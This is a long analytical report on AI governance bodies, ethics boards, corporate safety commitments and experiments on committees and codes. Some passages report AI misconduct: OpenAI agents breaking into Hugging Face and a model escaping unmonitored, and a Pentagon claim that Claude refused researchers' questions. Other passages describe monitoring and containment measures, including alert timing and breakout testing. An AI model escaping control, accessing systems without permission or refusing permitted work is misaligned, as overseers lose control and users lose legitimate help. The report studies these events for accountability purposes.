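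A chair this senior is useful because criticism directly reaches someone who can act on it. But the same person runs the department under scrutiny, convenes the panel, decides whether a member's conflict of interest disqualifies them, and is responsible for the advice ministers receive. Outside members may not disclose the panel's discussions beyond what the ministry makes public, so a member whose warning never reached a minister would have no permitted way to tell the public.

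In *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the Ministry of Defence calls the panel "instrumental" in developing the principles and says that it advised on the 2022 defence AI strategy, reviewed draft policy and examined real cases. The panel had met ten times by October 2025, roughly once every five months over more than four years. If each meeting lasted two hours, the panel spent about 20 hours in session while AI went from a specialist subject to something that nearly every part of the armed forces wanted to use. Members also comment on drafts between meetings, so the total was higher.

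The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) record that five outside experts attended a meeting that May and four sent apologies. One of the four was Richard Moyes, whose organisation, Article 36, campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons. The post of chief scientific adviser, one of the panel's four official seats, was vacant.

Officials told the panel that the ministry had already issued its rulebook on dependable AI internally, and that they wanted advice on putting it into practice "rather than taking feedback on the text". The panel may have commented on an earlier draft, as the 2025 report implies, but by this meeting its members could no longer change the text, which staff across the ministry had begun to follow.

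Participants warned that ethical risk assessments could become a box-ticking exercise and suggested that suppliers include a control for adjusting the degree of human involvement. The second main subject was urgent wartime purchases, where the ministry wanted to know how to balance speed against testing. One participant argued that it would be "questionable" to give up reliability for speed, and others noted that less testing might require more explanation of how a system works. A security company rushing an AI tool to a hospital under attack faces much the same choice.

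The minutes don't record who made any of these points, so a reader can't separate the outside experts' advice from the officials' opinions. They also record no vote, dissent or formal recommendation, and the ministry therefore had nothing specific to accept or reject. The panel may well have changed officials' minds in conversation, but to show this the ministry would need to publish a list of changes with the advice behind each one. Conflicts of interest were to be published under the terms of reference. In 2024, when the panel was about three years old, officials said they would contact members to compile them. One of the experts present worked for BAE Systems, Britain's largest defence company.

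Parliament has had a more visible effect on the panel than the panel has had on policy. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems criticised the panel's narrow remit and lack of openness. The committee wanted the panel to examine how the principles worked in practice, and asked the government to publish its terms of reference, membership, agendas and minutes. In February 2024 the government accepted the case for more openness but kept the panel advisory. The terms of reference had ruled out publishing minutes, but in May officials told members that the ministry had released the earlier ones and would routinely publish later ones. Most of that meeting was about how the principles worked in practice. The committee had no power over the ministry and obtained these changes mostly by making public requests that the government had to answer.

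### NATO's board and the US federal working group

NATO's defence ministers created the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022 to help turn the alliance's principles into practice. Each member country can nominate a representative. The board's first task was a certification standard that would let governments and companies check whether a new AI system meets the principles, and NATO intended to finish it by the end of 2023. This task is more concrete than the British panel's, because a standard gives an assessor something to test. But little is publicly known about how the standard works in practice, including whether any country has refused a system because of it. The board also could not impose a standard on a reluctant ally, because each country controls its own forces.

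The US federal group is too new to judge. On 14 October 2026 Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, announced that the council of agency security chiefs had formed a working group on AI security governance. MeriTalk reports that Duffy wants the group to think about future decision-making with highly capable AI and to provide a framework for governing such systems while people and machines learn to work together. He also wants agencies to move slowly towards machines that deal directly with one another.

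The group's members work for the organisations that run these networks, so the group could put its advice into practice faster than outside experts, but its members would also be writing rules for themselves. It is unknown who belongs to the group, when it will report or whether the public will see its work.

### Power, secrecy, tenure and speed

| Body | Power | Openness | Security of tenure | Speed |
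|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Equities Review Board | Decides, subject to appeal | Public charter, secret decisions, a count of disclosures | Executive policy, with reports required by law | Monthly meetings and deadlines in days |
| UK Equities Process | Decides | Public outline, secret decisions, a judge with access | Government policy with outside oversight | Kept flaws reviewed at least yearly |
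| Cyber Safety Review Board | Advised, and couldn't compel evidence | Full public reports | Executive order; members dismissed in one day | About five to eight months a review |
| UK Ministry of Defence panel | Advises | Minutes now public, without names | Members serve by invitation | Ten meetings by October 2025 |
| NATO review board | Develops standards and advises | Little published | National nominees | Unknown |
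| US federal working group | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The bodies with the power to decide are the hardest for outsiders to check, and the most open body had neither power nor protection. This is partly unavoidable, because decisions about secret flaws have to stay secret for a time. The UK arrangement suggests a way to make powerful bodies easier to check. A company could let its review body decide in private but give one independent person access to everything and the right to state publicly whether the body followed its own rules.

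Formal rules about who runs a body also last only as long as the organisation around it. The 2017 charter made the White House cybersecurity coordinator the director of the US equities process, and the White House abolished the coordinator post six months later. The charter had allowed for a successor, so someone else could take over as director. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026) reports that the White House is now reorganising again and that its cyber policy teams will move under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. A statement of priorities should likewise assign each duty to a role and name a deputy, because otherwise a resignation could stop the reviews.

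Speed varies most, which is reasonable because investigating a broken security culture takes longer than voting on a router. But eight months is a long time to wait for lessons about AI when the models improve so quickly. The transport board usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month of a crash, giving the known facts without judging the cause. If a cyber board had done the same after the November outages, it could have told hospitals by Christmas whether to slow down their patching.

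## Case histories: AI and technology companies

A company can create, ignore or close a review body without a law or an executive order. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, followed much of its AI ethics board's advice for several years, then bypassed the board on a far more contentious product. Companies can also rewrite their published promises, as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have done. In 2026, Anthropic kept one promise despite pressure from the US military, which responded by shutting the company out of defence contracts.

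### Axon's AI ethics board

Axon set up its AI ethics board in 2018 with outside academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. In June 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, because the technology wasn't reliable enough and made more mistakes with women and people of colour. Axon agreed. It wasn't selling such a product at the time, so it gave up only possible future sales. The members later recalled, in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), that Axon had also withdrawn a tool for collecting data from social media. Axon rejected some of the board's other advice, and the members accepted this because they knew their role was advisory.

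The board then spent more than a year on a plan for drones armed with Tasers. Axon proposed a small pilot in which police would use the drone only where it might keep an officer from firing a gun. In spring 2022 the members voted 8–4 against the pilot. They knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also told the company what controls a pilot would need and began writing a public report.

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to station in schools and other public places, where AI-monitored cameras would activate them. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that the board had never considered using the drones against mass shootings. Its chair, Barry Friedman, had begged Smith to consult the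 board first, as its operating principles required. Nine of the 12 members resigned within days, and Axon suspended the project.

Smith called it unfortunate that the members had left before Axon could address their technical questions, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. He understandably wanted to act quickly after a massacre, but Friedman pointed out that Axon couldn't have had anything ready for a couple of years. An emergency can justify acting before a review, but waiting two weeks for the board would have made almost no difference to when a school could get a drone.

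The resignations temporarily stopped the project after the vote had failed to do so. In September 2022, Axon announced a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, led by one of its executive vice presidents. A year later, The Markup found no public reports or operating principles from the council, and Axon appeared to have removed the old board's reports from its website. The company had bought a Belgian drone maker and was still exploring Taser drones, although it had none for sale.

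A review body should therefore publish its advice somewhere the company can't delete it. The members' resignation statement is still easy to find because the Policing Project, which Friedman founded at New York University, put it on its own site. Axon also faced no penalty for failing to consult the board. A better rule would let the board publish its draft advice at once if management announced a decision without consulting it.

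Google announced an outside AI council, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, on 26 March 2019, with eight members who were to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew, and Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had given any advice.

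Google had wanted a range of political views, which is reasonable for a body that advises on contested questions. But it announced the names without first explaining how it had chosen them, so the argument about James grew into one about whether the council should exist. A security company could avoid some of this by publishing its selection criteria and asking staff and clients for objections before it appoints anyone.

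### Two promises that companies withdrew

Google's best-known promise about AI also came out of a staff protest. In 2018 thousands of employees objected to Project Maven, in which the company's AI helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google then published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles with a version that had no such list.

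James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, the executives who announced the change, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together, including on national security. In the new text, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Human Rights Watch replied that the change showed why voluntary principles can't replace binding law. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's ethical AI team, expected the company to start working on technology that could kill people.

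When Google published its original principles in 2018, it said it would continue to work with the military on cyber security, training, and search and rescue, so it didn't need to drop its list of prohibited uses to work on cyber defence. It could have narrowed the ban on weapons and explained which uses it now accepted. Instead it added a note to the 2018 announcement pointing to the new principles. It left journalists to report what was missing and didn't say who had approved the change.

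In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one company does little good if others carry on. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its influence over safety research and regulation. Anthropic also thought that no single company could meet some of the strictest security requirements in the old policy. The new version replaces the promise with a published roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, with outside review in some cases.

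Critics answered that the old promise was valuable because it didn't depend on competitors. A company with a long lead can pause without losing much, so the new condition keeps the commitment for the cases where it is easiest to honour. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has such a lead. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told *Time* that he understood the change but worried that, without firm thresholds, the danger could grow gradually and no single moment would cause alarm.

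Version 2 already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same danger level without adequate ones. The earlier promise was therefore weaker than it sounded, and the change in February would have been less surprising to anyone who knew about that clause.

Anthropic handled the revision better than Google did. Under the policy's existing procedure, the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. Anthropic also numbered and dated the new version, explained it, and kept the old ones available. But it didn't give the public the notice period that the asymmetric rule described earlier requires. That rule also requires a second approval from outside, which a board that answers for the company's commercial success only partly provides.

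Both companies gave competition as a reason, which any company could do at almost any time. A statement of priorities can prepare for this by specifying what evidence about competitors would justify a change. An outsider can check whether a rival has released an equally capable model to the public, but not whether "competition has increased".

### Anthropic's limits on military use

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. Talks collapsed in the winter of 2025–26. On 3 March the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain under two laws. The government normally applies the label "supply chain risk" to companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

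The Pentagon argues that a supplier shouldn't be able to restrict a military operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), its evidence was that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

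Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic barred uses such as battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Many of the Pentagon's suppliers make weapons, so he saw a risk in a model they couldn't use for that work. He described much broader restrictions than the two that Anthropic defends. The two sides may disagree about what the terms mean as well as whether they are acceptable.

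Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its views. The designation went further than a customer switching suppliers over terms it dislikes, because it could also stop defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, agreed with Anthropic, called the first designation "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026), and permanently blocked it. According to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026), her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude but not to turn a contract dispute into a wider campaign against the company.

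On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation two to one. Both rulings can stand because the laws define the risk differently. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the first law is about what an "adversary" might do to a system, while the second covers "any person". The majority therefore didn't think the government had to show hostile intent. It also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company had spoken publicly about AI safety. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

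One part of the majority's reasoning could affect many other suppliers. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority still found a risk, partly because Anthropic trains the model and could supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Every developer trains its models, and most train them to refuse some requests. A security company whose AI agent won't act on a system without the owner's permission might face the same complaint from a government agency that wanted it to do so.

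On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports its argument that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broad legal question. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court doesn't appear to have decided yet. The second designation remains in force, but contractors have to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them in writing to do so.

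The dispute shows that a company can keep a published limit even when a very powerful customer objects. Anthropic lost military business but still went public on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion. A 40-person firm that earned most of its income from one defence contract would probably have given in or closed. The dispute is weaker evidence that the limits controlled what the military did, because the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, and outsiders can't check whether each use stayed within Anthropic's terms.

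The government has also treated Anthropic's cyber tools differently from its other products. In May, Michael described the Mythos model as "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch flaws. Officials help Anthropic review applications for its highest access tier. An agency may reject a supplier's limits on other uses and still badly want its help with defence, which gives the supplier some bargaining power.

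OpenAI has published rather similar limits and kept its contracts. Its national security principles, published on 8 July, rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI added that companies should help inform such decisions and "not make them alone". The published principles don't show whether the difference in treatment comes from contract wording, from who decides whether a use breaks the rules, or from politics.

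A security company can reduce the danger by agreeing these points before a client depends on it. The contract could name someone outside both organisations to decide whether a use breaks a limit. It could also require the company to keep existing defences running for 90 days if the two sides part, so that a hospital or a military base stays protected while it finds another supplier. Both clauses would make a sudden break less likely, though they wouldn't stop a government from using its legal powers.

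### OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council and its other safety bodies

OpenAI announced the Frontier Risk Council in December 2025, saying the council would begin with cyber security and later cover other advanced capabilities. Members' advice was to feed directly into the company's tests and safeguards. OpenAI promised to share more soon, but a year later no list of members, terms of reference or advice from the council appears to be public.

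The council may have met often and given good advice in private. During 2026 OpenAI had to decide who should get its most permissive cyber models and what to do after its own models broke into Hugging Face, and experienced defenders would have had a lot to contribute. But there is no council record that a hospital could check to see whether anyone outside OpenAI questioned those decisions.

Two other bodies have clearer roles. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior OpenAI employees, examines what a model can do and recommends safeguards. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leaders may accept or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The committee, formed in May 2024, originally included employees. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent committee of directors, chaired by Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University,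 with the power to delay a release.

The council would presumably supply outside knowledge that the other two lack, but OpenAI hasn't published a procedure for passing its advice to them. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. The word "may" leaves open which decisions go to them. If the council advised against giving a model to a group of users, outsiders wouldn't know whether the directors had heard about it.

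The people who do the testing matter as much as the committees that read the results. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed. A published list of who is responsible for each kind of test would have made the dispute much easier to settle.

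On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives two reasons. OpenAI had concluded that its Astra model might have reached "Critical", the framework's highest level of cyber capability, and the Hugging Face incident, in which nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, had shown that OpenAI's precautions were too weak.

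The most concrete change was a new monitoring system that examines activity inside a model to check all the text it produces. OpenAI made it compulsory for a major stage of training its strongest models and for every use of Astra with tools. It adds about 20% to the computing needed. It is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. In that time, an agent taking 2,000 actions an hour, like the one in the hospital test described earlier, could take 1,000. Other safeguards are therefore needed to prevent accidents, though this kind of monitoring can limit them.

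By November OpenAI had added several safeguards. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out so that engineers can find weaknesses first. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. OpenAI has introduced safety cases, structured and evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI needed more time to meet its own standards.

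These rules are stricter than the ones they replaced, and because OpenAI was tightening them, it was right to act first and explain afterwards. Rewriting the framework calls for more caution. In December 2025 Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* described "Critical" as the level at which a model is unsafe to release to the public. A company that redefines such a level just as a model reaches it has an obvious interest in the outcome, even if the old definition was out of date. OpenAI does not appear to have published a finished replacement for the framework. When it does, it should mark each change, as the Federal Reserve does, and include the board committee's view.

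OpenAI was more candid in another revision. On 29 October it reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values, including faithfulness to what people intend. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admitted its models don't yet fully live up to the new text. An organisation could likewise mark in its statement of priorities which promises it already keeps and which it is still working towards.

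### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court ruled against it, Anthropic signed an agreement on AI safety with the same government. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as did President Trump. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* sets out its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for cyber attacks and for attempts to get into systems they shouldn't.
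2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the reports from both.

The arrangement is familiar from banking, and it is sound because managers shouldn't be the only people who judge their own controls. It also lets companies change their technical methods without waiting for a new regulation. The fourth layer closely resembles a committee OpenAI already had.

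The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The text includes no penalties, and no government agency supervises compliance. The text doesn't name the auditors or set out what they must test, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and give it an easy task. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) quotes the president describing the approach as "self-policing". The accord addresses whether models behave safely, but not which defenders should get them first.

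At a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put the internal controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. The task force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report should appear at about the same time.

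Settling on dates within ten weeks is quick by the standards of the bodies in the earlier case histories. But the auditors are to start a month before the companies must finish the standards for what will be audited. That might help if the auditors comment on the drafts, as long as they don't end up assessing their own suggestions. In October, OpenAI had already gone further than the accord by telling California's governor that it would support a legal requirement for annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast.

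The December announcement gives no date for publishing the auditors' findings. Hospitals and water utilities that rely on these companies' models would learn a good deal from even a short public summary giving the auditor's name, the controls tested and the number of problems still open. Before the audits begin, the companies could agree to publish one, while none of them knows whose results will look worst.

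## Experiments, surveys and audits: do written commitments and committees change decisions?

Nobody can tell from single cases how Axon would have behaved without its ethics board, or how Anthropic would have behaved in its dispute with the Pentagon without its published limits. Experiments can provide a comparison by giving some people a code or a committee and others neither. Most have used students and invented problems, and the results are more encouraging for committees than for codes. Surveys and audits cover real companies, but often measure what a company reports rather than what it does.

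### A code of ethics with no measurable effect

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, says its code of ethics should serve as a basis for decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They asked each person to imagine starting as lead developer at a fictional company. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others were told it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version and could open the full text.

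Everyone then answered 11 dilemmas, choosing between two actions or saying they were unsure. In one, a developer could copy company data to a personal drive to work at home, or stay late at the office. Another was about writing software that cheats a test, much as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars' exhaust emissions.

Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals answered any of the dilemmas. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code said they would write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't see it. The result for students was the same when the researchers left out the two who had barely looked at the background page.

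The code may still have had an effect. With so few professionals, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 27 percentage points, and would often miss a smaller one. On a dilemma about the responsibility to report something, 74% of all participants who saw the code picked the same action, against 62% of the others. That gap could easily be chance, but it could also be a useful effect that the study was too small to confirm. The comparison group had also just read that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment tested what a code adds to that message. And McNamara and colleagues measured what people said they would do; they may act more or less honestly at work.

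An enforced statement of priorities works differently from a text that someone reads once. In the experiment, nobody checked the answers and there was no penalty for ignoring the code. Network blocks and required approvals, like those in the earlier hospital test, work even if the tester has forgotten the statement. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that emailing staff a statement will change their decisions, but it isn't evidence against standards that an assessor can check.

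None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Nobody assigned students at random to know about the scandal, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways. The result may still be useful, because a security company could cheaply print a real incident beside each fixed limit, such as the Hugging Face break-in beside the rule on acting without an owner's permission.

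### Why studies of business codes disagree

*The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) reviews 79 studies of codes that companies write for their own managers and staff. Of these studies, 35% reported a positive effect, 16% a weak positive effect, 33% no significant relationship and 14% mixed results. One study suggested that codes could do harm.

These percentages are shares of studies, so they don't measure how often codes work in companies. If every code helped a little and each study had a 50% chance of detecting the benefit, about half the studies would report no significant effect. The studies also defined codes and success differently. For example, some tested whether a code reduced fraud, and others whether it improved a company's reputation.

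Results also depended on the method. Of the 79 studies, 61% asked people for their impressions of what happened at work, and questionnaires generally gave more favourable results than other methods. In one survey, 91% of managers were satisfied with their own company's code, but this is weak evidence because managers are likely to favour it. Only four studies used more objective records. One compared 485 US manufacturers and found that having a code made a slight but not significant difference to how often regulators took civil action against them. In another, damage to company vehicles at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport fell by 25% in the six months after a code came in, though other changes in those months may have contributed.

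Cause and effect are hard to separate even with good records. A company may write a code because it is already in legal trouble, which would make codes look ineffective or even harmful. Kaptein and Schwartz therefore recommend following companies over a long period instead of comparing those with and without codes at one moment.

Enforcement and support probably explain some of the disagreement. In an exercise where students worked through a manager's in-tray, a code seemed to have an effect only when it came with sanctions. A 1994 survey by the Ethics Resource Center, a US non-profit, found that employees had a worse opinion of behaviour at work where the company had a code but did nothing to support it, and a better opinion where it also had ethics training and an ethics office. A later meta-analysis found that codes, enforcement and the support of top management all had a positive effect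 on decisions and behaviour.

This evidence also has a weakness, because a company that pays for training and an ethics office is probably better run in other ways. But the pattern is plausible, and one of the experiments shows why. Participants imagined that their boss had made a large error in a report, which made a break-even project look profitable, and wanted them to destroy the correct figures. Some learned that the company's code gave amnesty to anyone who told the boss's superior. Their answers differed by only 3% from those of participants whose code didn't mention amnesty. The researchers concluded that codes don't really work, but Kaptein and Schwartz think the experiment showed only that the boss had more influence. A duty engineer at a security company who is ordered to skip a check is in much the same position. A promise of protection in the statement may not be enough if the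 engineer still has to work for the same manager.

Kaptein and Schwartz also found no study that related a code's effect to how the company had developed or updated it. Other writers had suggested that codes need periodic revision, or that more frequent revision might make them more effective, but by 2008 nobody had tested either idea.

### Groups and individuals in a simulated central bank

The economist Alan Blinder left his post as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve believing that committees were slow. Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, tested this by having 100 Princeton students run a simulated economy, both alone and in groups of five. In each of a game's 20 simulated quarters, the players saw the latest unemployment and inflation figures and chose an interest rate. Sometime in the first ten quarters, demand permanently rose or fell. The players didn't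 know when it would change or in which direction, and random noise in the figures made the change harder to spot.

The score for each quarter was

*s* = 100 − 10|*U* − 5| − 10|*π* − 2|,

where *U* is unemployment and *π* is inflation, both in per cent. A player with 6% unemployment and 3% inflation would score 80. Each change in the interest rate cost 10 points, so it didn't pay to react to every new figure. A review body has a similar problem. It has to work out from imperfect evidence whether conditions have really changed, and every revision of a ranking disrupts somebody's plans.

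| | Individuals | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85.3 | 88.3 |
| First change of interest rate in the wrong direction | 15.7% | 9.5% |
| Average delay before the first change | 2.45 quarters | 2.30 quarters |

The groups did better, and the small difference in delay could easily be chance. Requiring a group to be unanimous rather than decide by majority also made no real difference. Blinder and Morgan got very similar results from a second experiment, in which students had to guess how the mix of coloured balls in an urn had changed.

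These experiments measured speed by how much new data people wanted before they acted. Blinder and Morgan didn't time the discussions, but they were sure that groups took longer in the urn experiment. The students also didn't have to find a date when five busy people could meet. The results therefore suggest that a review body needn't wait for more evidence than one manager would, but they don't show that it can respond to an emergency as quickly.

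The groups' advantage was smaller than it would have been if their members' mistakes had been unrelated. In that case, with each of the five members making the wrong first move 15.7% of the time, a majority would have been wrong only about 3% of the time. The groups were wrong 9.5% of the time, probably because all five members saw the same noisy figures and were often misled together. If so, a review body will gain more from members with different information, such as a hospital engineer and someone who tracks criminal groups, than from five people who read the same report.

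Researchers have repeated the main result at two other universities. Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, tested 252 students at Berkeley. Groups scored 86.6 and individuals 81.1, again with no difference in delay. Groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four. In some sessions, the student who had scored highest alone led the group, with a casting vote and double pay, but these groups did no better than the rest. A review body probably doesn't need more than a handful of members or a long search for an exceptional chair.

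Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), in *Committees Versus Individuals*, ran a similar game at the London School of Economics with 170 students in 34 committees. Members voted on separate computers, and the computer applied the median of the five votes, which removed the effect of one or two very bad votes. Members could also see the others' votes, without names, and seem to have learned from them. Talking to one another did not improve the scores.

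A review body could easily copy the voting method by having each member write down a ranking before anyone speaks. It should still hold a discussion, because its members may know different things. The students had few facts to share because they all had the same figures, but the dissenting member in the earlier example of a revision knew something about hospital engineers that her colleagues might not have known.

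Students are imperfect substitutes for an expert board. Blinder and Morgan acknowledge that real central bankers face a far more complicated economy but also have much more knowledge and experience, and a staff of analysts. The results from Berkeley and London suggest that weaker players gain most from a group, so experts might gain less. The students also shared a goal, because a formula set their pay. In a real review body, one member may want to protect hospitals, another may work for a firm hoping for trusted access, and no regular score measures their decisions. The experiments are good evidence that groups make fewer errors of judgement when the goal is clear, but they can't show how well a group settles a dispute over the goal itself, which is a large part of ranking hospitals against water utilities.

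The students also had no published strategy to defend. The Federal Reserve's committee, which had one, raised interest rates a year after inflation passed its goal. An experiment would more closely resemble the situation of a body that reviews a statement if some groups first announced how they would act and others didn't.

### What an audit of public promises measures

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about AI safety and security. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and whether it has a programme to detect theft by its own staff. They answered each question from documents the companies had published by the end of 2024.

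The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13%. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on 76%. The team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers would probably have agreed more often if the commitments had been clearer. One, for instance, was to work towards "protecting children", with no explanation of what would count.

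A company earns a point by publishing evidence that it did something. A company without the point may not have done it, or may have done it and published nothing. Suppose one developer keeps its models on isolated machines and watches closely for theft, but says nothing about either. Another publishes a page describing the same controls but stopped using them last year. Only the second developer would get the points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly.

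The distinction matters most for security. The companies scored lowest, 17% on average, on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got more than two of the three points. Some secrecy here is reasonable, but each of the three questions was answered publicly by at least one company, so the others could probably say more without much risk.

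The second-lowest average was 34%, for rewards to outsiders who report flaws, and half the companies scored zero. Secrecy is a much weaker excuse here, because a reward that nobody has heard of won't attract many reports.

Some points were also easier to earn than they look. A company that makes no audio or images got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because all had joined the same government consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, however, had published evidence of sharing non-public information with the government. A hospital choosing a supplier would therefore learn more from the answers to three or four relevant questions than from the total.

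The scores also don't show that the commitments changed anything, because there are no scores from before 2023 to compare them with. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the eight that followed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the gap is that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it anyway.

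OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about 18 months after the period the scores cover. The audit measured published evidence of certain practices, not how well OpenAI could contain its models, so the break-in doesn't make the company's 83% wrong, but it does show why a buyer shouldn't read a high score as a safety rating. The outside auditors promised under the 2026 White House accord could examine internal records, which would come much closer to measuring conduct.

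Ratings of safety frameworks measure the quality of the text. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practice from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%. Most of the frameworks set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and no capability level at which the company would pause development.

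These ratings also don't measure conduct, because a company can ignore a strong framework or carefully follow a weak one. But they can be updated as soon as the text changes. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, raters could have recorded the change that day, whereas its effect on the company's decisions may take years to appear. A low score can also reflect the rater's assumptions. A rater who wants numerical limits on risk will mark down a company without them, even if nobody can yet estimate the risk well enough for such a limit to be meaningful.

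### A committee that reviews police data tools

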